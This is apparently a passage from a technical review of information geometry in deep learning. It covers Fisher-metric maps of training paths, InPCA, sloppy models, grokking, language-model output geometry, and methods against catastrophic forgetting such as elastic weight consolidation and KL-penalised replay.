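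For small changes, the Bhattacharyya distance is one-eighth of the squared Fisher length, so despite its name it behaves like a squared distance. When the coin moved from 0.50 to 0.60, the Fisher length was about 0.20 and the Bhattacharyya distance was 0.0051.

### Measuring progress

Networks train at different speeds, so two networks that follow the same path can look different when compared after the same number of epochs. Mao and colleagues instead compare networks that have made equal progress towards the truth.

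They define progress with the square-root map that turned the family of coins into part of a circle. The square roots of an image's ten probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1, and the angle between two such points is half the Fisher length between the predictions. Ignorance and truth are 71.6 degrees apart on every image's sphere. The shortest path between them, or geodesic, follows a great circle on each of the 50,000 spheres, at the same rate on all of them. Halfway along it, the correct class has probability cos²(35.8°) ≈ 0.66 on every image.

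A network's progress is the position, from 0 to 1, of the point on this geodesic that is closest to the network by average angle. In the experiments, progress tracked training error closely (R² = 0.95). However, Mao and colleagues show that a ten-class network that is always certain has a progress of 1 even if it is wrong on two-thirds of the images.

The geodesic is also the path that natural gradient flow would take from ignorance if the weights could change every prediction independently. The loss on an image depends only on the angle between the prediction and the truth, so steepest descent follows the great circle.

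### An embedding with negative squared distances

Mao and colleagues mapped the networks using intensive principal component analysis (InPCA). Ordinary multidimensional scaling treats a table of numbers as squared distances and looks for points in space that reproduce them, but such points don't always exist for the Bhattacharyya distances.

Suppose three coins have chances of heads of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99. The Bhattacharyya distance is 0.256 from the fair coin to either of the others, and 1.614 between those two. If these are squared distances, a triangle with the coins as corners would have sides of 0.51, 0.51 and 1.27. No such triangle exists, because the two short sides add up to less than the long one.

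InPCA solves the problem by allowing axes along which squared differences are subtracted instead of added. The two biased coins sit at −0.635 and 0.635 on an ordinary axis, with the fair coin at 0. The fair coin also differs from both by 0.384 along a second, negative axis, so its squared distance to each is 0.635² − 0.384² ≈ 0.256, as required. Physicists use the same arithmetic for space and time in special relativity, so the negative axes are called "time-like". Two points can look far apart on the map and still be at distance zero if their squared separations along the two kinds of axis cancel.

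For m networks, the method subtracts the row and column averages from the m-by-m table of distances, multiplies it by −½ and finds its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue gives one axis, which is time-like if the eigenvalue is negative. With all the axes, the map reproduces every distance exactly. A map with only the d largest axes leaves an error, and the "explained stress" measures how small it is:

explained stress = 1 − √( sum of λ² over the omitted axes / sum of λ² over all axes ).

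### The same few dimensions

Mao and colleagues trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, combining six networks (fully connected, two purely convolutional designs, a small and a large residual network, and a vision transformer) with three optimisers and various batch sizes, weight decay levels, data augmentation methods and random starts. They saved each network about 70 times, which gave 151,407 checkpoints. A smaller experiment on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, gave 792 checkpoints from two residual networks and a transformer.

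| Predictions on | Dimensions of prediction space | Stress explained by 3 dimensions | Stress explained by 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | 450,000 | 76% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 90,000 | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet, 50,000 training images | 49,950,000 | 84% | 96% |

The paths bend well away from the geodesic in the middle of training. A network on the geodesic would learn every image at the same rate, but real networks probably learn easy images first and confusing ones later.

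Not every checkpoint lay close to the common path. Some networks became confidently wrong, mostly early in training with large batches or later with the Adam optimiser. Many returned to the path with further training.

### Architecture, size and starting point

Architecture made the largest difference to the path, followed by the optimiser and batch size. The convolutional networks formed one cluster, and the fully connected networks and transformers formed another. Within each cluster, networks with equal progress were about 0.1 apart in Bhattacharyya distance. Networks with the same configuration but different random starts were typically within about 0.05 of their average.

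Those numbers are closer to squared lengths than to lengths, so comparing them directly with the 1.15 from ignorance to truth makes them look too small. If a distance of 0.1 is spread evenly over the images, it is an angle of 25 degrees on each sphere, compared with 72 degrees from ignorance to truth. The paths are not identical, though they are much more alike than the networks' weights.

The large residual network (43.9 million weights) followed nearly the same path as the small one (0.3 million) but moved along it faster. Its median test error was also lower, 9.6% compared with 17.6%. Mao and colleagues conjecture that better training methods might let small networks match large ones, but a small network may not be able to travel as far along the shared path.

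To test networks that start far from ignorance, the researchers trained a convolutional network to fit random labels, using three sets of them, and then trained it on the correct labels. The geodesic from random labels to the truth stays at least 0.8 from ignorance, but the networks came within 0.1 to 0.5 of ignorance. Most joined the usual path within about three epochs. Three dimensions explained more than 87% of the stress. On test images, these networks left the usual path again late in training and ended with a higher error.

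### What the explained stress leaves out

Explained stress is calculated from the squares of the eigenvalues, so large ones count for more. Suppose three eigenvalues are 10, 5 and 2, and a thousand others are 0.1 each. The first three explain 73% of the stress but make up only 15% of the sum of the eigenvalues. Explained stress can therefore be high even when there are many small differences in other directions. Mao and colleagues also report a measure based on the errors in the distances themselves, which reached only 56% for test predictions with ten dimensions.

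A single path can also look low-dimensional just because it behaves like a random walk. A long random walk in a space of very many dimensions has a share 6/(π²k²) of its variance along its k-th principal direction. The first three directions hold 83% of the variance and, by the formula above, explain 92% of the stress. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a study of how language models can compress text into a few tokens, compared its optimisation paths with random walks and found that much of the low dimensionality in small models could arise this way. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), which maps the paths of small transformers in function space, also warns that principal components of time series need careful interpretation.

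This objection doesn't explain why thousands of paths share the same dimensions. Independent random walks would each have their own principal directions, so three dimensions would capture almost none of the variation across 2,296 of them. The weights do behave roughly like independent random walks. When Mao and colleagues analysed the weights of one configuration from several random starts, the variance explained by the top few components fell in proportion to the number of starts. A single path through weight space can still be low-dimensional. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) found that two to six principal components of a network's path were enough to rebuild a final network with 95% of the original accuracy.

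Nearly all the networks start close to ignorance and most end close to the truth, so it is unsurprising that their paths through prediction space share one direction. It is more informative that the paths also bend in similar ways between those two points. Mao and colleagues built a new map from just four points: ignorance, truth, and the average predictions of networks early and late in training. For networks outside the confidently wrong group, this map preserved the distances about as well as the first eight dimensions of the original map.

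### Does the result depend on the distance?

As a check, Mao and colleagues applied ordinary principal component analysis to the probabilities, which amounts to using the L2 metric. Three dimensions explained 91% of the variance on training images and 86% on test images. The low dimensionality therefore doesn't depend on the Fisher metric or on time-like axes.

The shape of the map depends on the choice of distance. With L2 distance, the architectures' training paths look clearly different, the geodesic is no longer far from all of them, and the confidently wrong networks don't stand out. L2 distance also barely separates networks near the end of training, because it doesn't stretch changes near certainty as the Fisher metric does. A symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence stretches the end of training even more than the Fisher metric, because it puts the truth infinitely far away.

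The L2 and Fisher views thus agree that training is low-dimensional and disagree about which networks are most alike.

### Sloppy models

Scientists had already found thin sets of predictions in other fields. In systems biology, a model of a cell's protein network can have dozens of unknown rate constants. When researchers fit such a model to data, the eigenvalues of its Fisher matrix typically span many orders of magnitude, so some combinations of constants can change greatly with little effect on the predictions. Researchers call these models "sloppy".

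The older explanation is that the models have limited flexibility. Suppose a model's output is a smooth function of one input x between −1 and 1, with a power series φ₀ + φ₁x + φ₂x² + …, and that φ_k is at most 2⁻ᵏ in size for every allowed setting of the parameters. The x¹⁰ term then adds or subtracts less than 0.001. The set of all possible predictions is long in one direction, narrower in the next and extremely thin in most others. Physicists call this shape a hyper-ribbon, and it arises however many parameters the model has.

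Large neural networks are much more flexible than this, since they can fit even random labels. In *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish the set of predictions a network could make, which fills prediction space, from the much smaller set it passes through during training. They argue that the second set is thin because of the task.

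*Optimization and variability can coexist* (Bauer, Bialek and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about biology. In its model of a retina, 1,141 randomly placed light receptors capture almost as much visual information as a perfect lattice. The paper attributes this tolerance to the problem the organism has to solve as well as to the organism's internal mechanisms.

### Data, starting weights and training time

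The 2025 analysis uses linear regression, where the effect of each factor can be calculated. To justify this choice, Mao and colleagues trained linear networks on CIFAR-10. These networks didn't fit the data perfectly, but they moved through a region of prediction space similar to that of deep networks. A map built only from the linear networks also preserved the deep networks' distances fairly well.

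In a linear model, the tangent kernel K depends only on the inputs. Each gradient step with learning rate α multiplies the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ by 1 − αλ. Mao and colleagues assume that the i-th eigenvalue falls geometrically with i, as e^(−c(i−1)). The eigenvalues for real images, text and sounds fall similarly steeply.

If the starting weights are tiny, every run begins with almost the same errors and follows almost the same curve. The paper proves that a few dimensions capture most of such a curve. For example, if the largest eigenvalue of K is a million times the smallest, the 21st principal component has less than 1% of the variance of the first, however long training lasts.

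Larger random starting weights spread the runs out. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the starting predictions vary in proportion to λ, but the resulting differences take about 1/(αλ) steps to fade. Small differences therefore last longest, and after enough steps each eigenvector contributes about equally to the total spread. The exact contribution is proportional to

(1 − (1 − αλ)^(2T)) / (2 − αλ)

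after T steps. With α = 0.5 and c = 1, the fourth and eighth eigenvectors contribute the following amounts, relative to the first:

| Steps of training | Fourth eigenvector | Eighth eigenvector |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 75% | 6.5% |
| 10,000 | 76% | 75% |

The number of dimensions therefore depends on how fast the data's eigenvalues fall, how large the starting weights are relative to the true ones, and how long training lasts. When the true weights were at least about nine times as large as the starting ones, Mao and colleagues found that fewer than three dimensions held 95% of the variance over a range of eigenvalue decays and training lengths. A faster decay reduces the spread from the starting weights in short runs, but it also weakens the proven bound on the shared curve.

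Experiments on deep networks suggest that the starting point matters at least as much as the data. In 2023, Mao and colleagues trained small networks on artificial inputs, some with rapidly falling eigenvalues and some with equal ones. When the networks started near ignorance, ten dimensions explained 87% of the stress in both cases, so thin paths do not require rapidly falling eigenvalues. Starting from ten distant points reduced the figure only to 85%. The 2025 paper overstates this result when it cites the experiments as evidence that distant starts destroy the low dimensionality. The data more clearly affected how quickly the paths merged. Networks from distant starts soon joined a common path when the eigenvalues fell rapidly, but stayed more separate when they were equal.

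### Grokked and steadily trained networks

Larger starting weights can also delay learning. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but starts to do well on new data only much later. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) switched between grokking and steady learning by multiplying the starting weights by a constant. Their two tasks were classifying 16-by-16 grids of simulated magnetic spins as ordered or disordered (the Ising task) and adding numbers modulo 113.

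To compare the paths, they took successive changes in the weights, s and s′, and calculated a cosine with the Fisher matrix F:

sᵀFs′ / √(sᵀFs · s′ᵀFs′).

A value of 1 means the two steps change the predictions in the same direction, and 0 means the changes are perpendicular. In the grokked Ising networks, the cosine peaked at nearly 1, noticeably higher than in the steadily trained ones. Before generalisation, the steps pointed almost directly towards zero weights, so weight decay was causing most of the movement. The networks showed no sign of learning better features during that time.

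Manning-Coe and colleagues conclude that grokking follows an approximately straight line in both tasks, but the evidence for modular addition is much weaker. In that task, the steps pointed less towards zero, and the networks gradually improved their internal features before accuracy rose. The two tasks are also hard to compare, because each step covered 200 epochs in the Ising task and one in modular addition, and longer steps average out more noise. A high cosine also doesn't show that a path is a geodesic, because it compares only neighbouring steps and uses the metric at one place.

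The final networks relied on the same features in both regimes: the energy of the spin grid in the Ising task, and sine and cosine waves in modular addition. They differed mainly in how efficiently they stored these features. In modular addition, some steadily trained networks tolerated the removal of far more weights than grokked ones did.

### Language models

The closest counterpart for language models is *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025). They followed Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, at five sizes from 410 million to 6.9 billion weights, and represented each checkpoint by the log-probabilities it assigns to 10,000 texts. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) had introduced this representation and shown that, after centring,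 squared distances between the vectors approximate Kullback–Leibler divergences.

Late in training, the weights kept drifting while the outputs stayed in a small region. The squared distance travelled by the weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as in a random walk. The squared distance travelled by the outputs grew only as the number of steps to the power 0.2, so ten times as many steps multiplied it by about 1.6. At the end of training, seven copies of the smallest model, trained from different random starts, differed by about 0.1 bits per byte of text, and models of different sizes differed by 0.15 to 1.7. These figures compare models at the same training step rather than at equal progress, so they don't show whether larger models take a different path or go further along the same one.

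Kishino and colleagues also complicate the idea of a thin path. If the late movement is a fractional Brownian motion (a random walk with correlated steps), an exponent of 0.2 implies a fractal dimension of about 10 for the outputs, compared with 2 for the weights. The outputs would then wander in a crumpled path within their small region, even if training as a whole follows a simple curve. Kishino and colleagues call their analysis of the causes preliminary.

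Language models also seem to learn in a common order. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 checkpoints from three architectures, with 14 million to 12 billion weights. The models' predictions first matched how often each word occurs, then how often it follows the previous word, and then how often it follows longer and longer sequences of words. Word frequency, these sequence statistics and similarity of meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variance in the predictions.

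More recent work applies similar geometry to the outputs of trained models. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) uses InPCA to map a language model's predicted probabilities. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, measured Fisher–Rao distances between a model's next-word predictions in different contexts, and tested whether the same pairs of contexts were also near or far apart in other models. Across ten models, the average rank correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.62 for distances between middle-layer activations.

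Picozzi also trained three architectures on pairs of artificial languages with known statistics. Changing the language changed the geometry almost exactly as those statistics predicted, while changing the architecture made little difference. This supports the view that the data determine the shared geometry, although accurate models of the same language must make similar predictions whatever their architecture. The result doesn't show whether they compute those predictions in the same way.

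## Keeping an old task while learning a new one

A network that has learned one task often forgets it when trained on another, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Training on both tasks together avoids this, but the old data may be unavailable or too large to keep. A common alternative is to add to the new task's loss a penalty that grows as the network moves away from its old solution. Researchers can measure that movement in the weights, using the Fisher metric, or in the outputs, using a function-space distance.

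### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived the best-known penalty from Bayes' rule. If the data for tasks A and B are independent, then for weights w,

log p(w | A, B) = log p(B | w) + log p(w | A) + constant.

The term log p(B | w) is minus the loss on task B, so everything that matters about task A is in log p(w | A). That function is too complicated to compute. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) replaces it with the logarithm of a bell curve centred on the old weights w*, and the diagonal of the Fisher matrix at w* sets how narrow the curve is for each weight. Training then minimises

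loss on B + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

where λ sets how much the old task counts.

The penalty also approximates a distance between functions, because for a small change δ in the weights, ½δᵀFδ is approximately the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new predictions. EWC measures sensitivity only at the old weights, drops third and higher powers of the change, and keeps only the diagonal of F, which ignores how changes in different weights combine.

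The network abx illustrates the error each simplification introduces. Suppose the old weights are a = b = 1, the noise variance is 1 and the inputs have mean square 1. The true divergence at new weights a and b is ½(ab − 1)². Every entry of the Fisher matrix at (1, 1) is 1, so the penalty for changing the weights by δ₁ and δ₂ is ½(δ₁ + δ₂)² with the full matrix and ½(δ₁² + δ₂²) with its diagonal.

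| New weights (a, b) | True divergence | Full Fisher matrix | Diagonal only (EWC, λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1.1) | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| (1.1, 0.91) | 0.0000005 | 0.00005 | 0.009 |
| (2, 0.5) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| (2, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| (3, 3) | 32 | 8 | 4 |

For small moves from (1, 1), the full Fisher matrix accurately estimates how much the function changes, but the diagonal, which EWC uses, does not. EWC's penalty is almost as large for (1.1, 0.91), which barely changes the function, as for (1.1, 1.1), which changes it much more. For large moves, even the full matrix fails. At (2, 0) the network has lost the old task completely, yet the full-matrix penalty is zero because the effects of the two weight changes cancel to first order at (1, 1).

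Confident classifiers have a similar problem. If a single weight is the logit and the old prediction has p = 0.99, the Fisher value is only 0.0099. If the prediction then reverses to p = 0.01, the quadratic estimate of the divergence is 0.42, but the true divergence is 4.5.

EWC still worked well in the original experiments. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used permuted MNIST, a series of tasks that each shuffle the pixels of handwritten digits in a different fixed order. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. A penalty that held all weights equally protected the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second, while EWC let the network do both. They also trained agents on ten Atari games in turn. Each game counted for at most one point, given for human-level play. Agents trained with EWC learned several games, while those trained without it never learned more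 than one, so their total score stayed below 1.

*Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that the original derivation covers only two tasks, and that Huszár questioned using the penalty for more. For example, suppose a network has a single weight, whose best value is 0 for task A and 1 for task B, and both tasks have a Fisher value of 1. With λ = 1, EWC settles at ½ after task B, which is the best value for the two tasks together. For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggest using a separate penalty centred on each earlier solution, here 0 and ½. Together these pull the weight towards ¼ instead of ½. A single penalty centred on ½, with the two Fisher values added, avoids this error.

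### Penalising changes in the outputs

Benjamin and colleagues instead store some old examples, along with the network's outputs on them at the end of the old task. While the network learns the next task, they penalise the L2 distance between its current outputs on those examples and the stored ones. This distance measures the change in outputs on the stored examples exactly, however far the weights move. In the network abx, one stored input is enough to make the penalty zero at (2, 0.5) and positive at (2, 0).

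The penalty doesn't constrain the function on inputs we didn't store. Suppose the old task gave a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often. If we store only (1, 0), w₂ can change freely, and the model's output on (0, 1) changes with it. The Fisher matrix averages over both inputs before we discard them. It is diagonal here and the model is linear, so EWC is exact.

Benjamin and colleagues found that a few hundred random examples are enough to estimate the L2 distance between two networks to within a few percent. But if training limits how much the network's outputs change on particular examples, measuring on those examples can underestimate the change on other inputs.

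Their test used eight permuted-MNIST tasks and a network with two hidden layers of 400 neurons, trained for ten epochs on each task. The memory held 1,024 examples, divided equally among the earlier tasks. They tracked accuracy on the first task as the network learned the other seven, and compared four alternatives:

| Method | What it does about old tasks | Accuracy on the first task, compared with the function penalty |
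|---|---|---|
| Adam | Nothing | Much lower, with the task almost forgotten |
| Adam with retraining | Trains on the same 1,024 examples every ten steps | Lower |
| EWC | Penalises weight changes by Fisher value | Lower |
| Synaptic intelligence | Penalises weight changes by each weight's past contribution to reducing the loss | Not lower |

The function penalty may have beaten retraining because retraining can overfit a small memory. It also beat EWC, but that result is less conclusive because Benjamin and colleagues tuned the strength of their own penalty but used published settings for EWC and synaptic intelligence.

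Synaptic intelligence is also closely related to EWC. *From Weights to Features* (2026) cites Benzing's finding that its importance scores approximate the square root of the Fisher information. If one weight has 10,000 times the Fisher value of another, synaptic intelligence therefore holds the first only about 100 times as firmly as the second. The function penalty's advantage disappeared with this different weighting of the same kind of penalty.

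Storing examples can take less memory than storing a Fisher matrix. EWC keeps the old weights and a Fisher value for each. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that this takes 1,148,820 numbers for their network, enough to store 1,465 digit images. For a network with 2,000 neurons per layer, it would be enough for 15,489. The comparison depends on image size, though. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the memory EWC uses for the smaller network would hold only seven of them.

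### Function distance without stored examples

Dhawan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance*, tried to combine the advantages of both penalties. Their method treats only the activation functions as linear, whereas EWC in effect treats the outputs as linear in the weights, so their method keeps the products of weights in different layers. It is exact for linear networks such as abx, where it would reproduce the table's column of true divergences.

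For a ReLU network, the method assumes that each hidden neuron stays active for the same inputs as before. It stores the mean and covariance of the inputs, rather than the inputs themselves, and how often each neuron is active. To estimate the distance, it draws random inputs with that mean and covariance, switches neurons on at random with the stored frequencies, and calculates how much the new weights change the output. The estimate can be inaccurate if the new weights switch many neurons on or off.

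The table gives average accuracy over all tasks after the last one. The "split" tasks introduce a few classes at a time.

| Method | Split MNIST | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 63.1% | 84.0% | 71.6% |
| Dhawan and colleagues, no stored examples | 99.6% | 96.4% | 74.3% |
| The same, with separate statistics for each class | 99.8% | 97.0% | 77.8% |
| Network linearised in its weights, with stored examples | 99.5% | 96.5% | 77.6% |

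Dhawan and colleagues attribute EWC's weakness to its second-order expansion, and they show on a small regression problem that forgetting occurs even with an exact linearisation. On the larger benchmarks, though, the diagonal approximation probably accounts for much of EWC's deficit, since the last row shows that linearising the network did little harm there when the method had stored examples.

Neither L2 distance nor KL divergence was consistently better for comparing outputs on CIFAR-100. The two results without stored examples used L2 distance, and switching to KL divergence lowered them to 72.4% and 74.0%. When Dhawan and colleagues gave a version of their method stored examples, KL divergence did better, with 78.3% against 76.2% for L2 distance.

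The memory savings also depend on the data. A covariance matrix for 32-by-32 colour images has about 9.4 million entries, as many numbers as 3,072 images. The version with separate statistics stores one such matrix for each class, but CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so storing all the images would take less memory.

### Language models that generate their own examples

*Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction* (2025) derives weight penalties, function penalties and replay (further training on old data) as special cases of one scheme. For language models, recent evidence favours methods that use outputs. *From Weights to Features* reports that weight penalties improve only modestly on ordinary fine-tuning, and that EWC couldn't reduce forgetting further without limiting new learning. Researchers still use EWC as a baseline; for example, *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses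 the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) estimates its Fisher diagonal from 100 batches of text, using the empirical Fisher.

One reason to penalise the KL divergence on old inputs is that it can measure forgetting directly. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that if the old predictions matched the true probabilities, the average divergence from old to new predictions equals the rise in the old task's cross-entropy loss.

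A language model can also generate text that resembles its training data, so it may not need stored examples. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They generated the replay text by prompting the original model with only a start-of-document marker. A KL penalty on this text almost eliminated forgetting on tests of science and general knowledge. Another group's training data worked equally well with the KL penalty, but ordinary training on that data made forgetting worse, perhaps because the model had to learn a new distribution.

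*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also combined replay with a KL penalty. The combination reduced forgetting more than sevenfold on average, with no loss of new learning.

No penalty can preserve both tasks if no function in the function set does both well. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of text, which nearly exhausted its capacity. When they fine-tuned it on Spanish, every improvement in Spanish made its English worse. A model of the same size with much less earlier training could improve its Spanish without losing English.

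### Predicting forgetting from the new task

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose that the KL divergence from the original model predicts forgetting, even when measured only on the new task's inputs. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which imitates answers from an outside source, with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's own successful answers more likely. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up objects. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting at equal performance on the new task.

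To look for the cause, they trained a small network on clothing images and on digits, where any digit of the correct parity counted as right. They then fine-tuned it on the digits and measured how much it forgot about the clothing. For several measures of change, the table shows the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explained.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original model to new | 0.96 |
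| KL divergence, new model to original | 0.93 |
| L2 distance between predicted probabilities | 0.56 |
| Weight change, weighted by the Fisher matrix | 0.58 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

The L2 distance between outputs did no better than the Fisher-weighted change in weights, so measuring outputs was not enough by itself. The Fisher matrix had the advantage of using the old task's inputs. For the language models, the KL divergence had an R² of 0.71.

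A small example shows why reinforcement learning might stay close to the original model. Suppose the original model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 to two correct answers and 0.2 to a wrong one. Removing the wrong answer and rescaling gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The KL divergence from this new distribution to the original is log(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. Imitating a teacher that always gives the less likely correct answer produces a divergence of log(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61.

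Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning finds the closest correct model, but their proof assumes conditions that neural networks don't generally meet. In the digit task, they chose supervised labels that kept the divergence as small as possible, and a network trained on these labels forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning.

Later tests of the prediction gave mixed results. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained two language models on new documents and correlated the divergence on those documents with forgetting in instruction-following and mathematics. All four correlations were positive for synthetic news (0.22 to 0.54), but three of the four were negative for biomedical text (−0.40 to −0.55). Each correlation was calculated from only a few training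 methods, so these results are weak evidence against a general law.

They also found that a KL penalty on the new documents was unreliable. After training on the news, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model's mathematics score fell from 49.9% to 24.5% without the penalty and to 27.6% with it. For a 3-billion-weight version, the penalty prevented nearly all the loss. The contrast with Marek and colleagues, whose penalty used text that resembled the old data, suggests that the choice of inputs matters.

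In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a case where a model trained with reinforcement learning forgot less despite a larger KL divergence. They measured the divergence on the old tasks, so the result isn't a direct test of Shenfeld and colleagues' prediction. A model can forget less despite a larger divergence because accuracy depends on which answer scores highest, while the divergence also reflects changes in confidence. The experiment covered one model, and the reinforcement learning started from the supervised model instead of the original.

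### Reinforcement learning or gentler training?

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also concludes that reinforcement learning forgets less because it trains on the model's own answers. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a model that mixes an old and a new behaviour. Supervised training on new data alone drives the old behaviour's share to zero, but if 20% of the training data is old, the best solution keeps that share at 20%. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) finds that a model trained with reinforcement learning can also lose the ability to solve some problems it could solve before, and that replay reduces the lasting losses.

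Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that training on a model's own answers is the key. They repeated earlier comparisons with lower learning rates and smaller batches. In a tool-use task, this cost supervised fine-tuning about 1 percentage point on the new task but preserved about 9 points on old ones. They then tuned supervised fine-tuning and self-distillation, a method that trains on the model's own answers, for both learning and retention:

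| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss on old tasks | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: loss on old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 points | 1.4 points | 37.0 points | 3.2 points |
| Bar exam questions | 23.3 points | 9.9 points | 26.7 points | 5.4 points |

Self-distillation was clearly better only on the bar exam, although it worked across a wider range of learning rates. Marek and colleagues found that lower rates require proportionally more training steps, whereas replay allowed fast training with little forgetting.

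Joshi and colleagues also looked for a warning sign of forgetting that doesn't require testing old abilities. Neither the size of the parameter changes nor the loss on the new task distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the rest. This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that unweighted parameter changes predict forgetting poorly, but it doesn't show whether gentler training works by keeping the KL divergence small.
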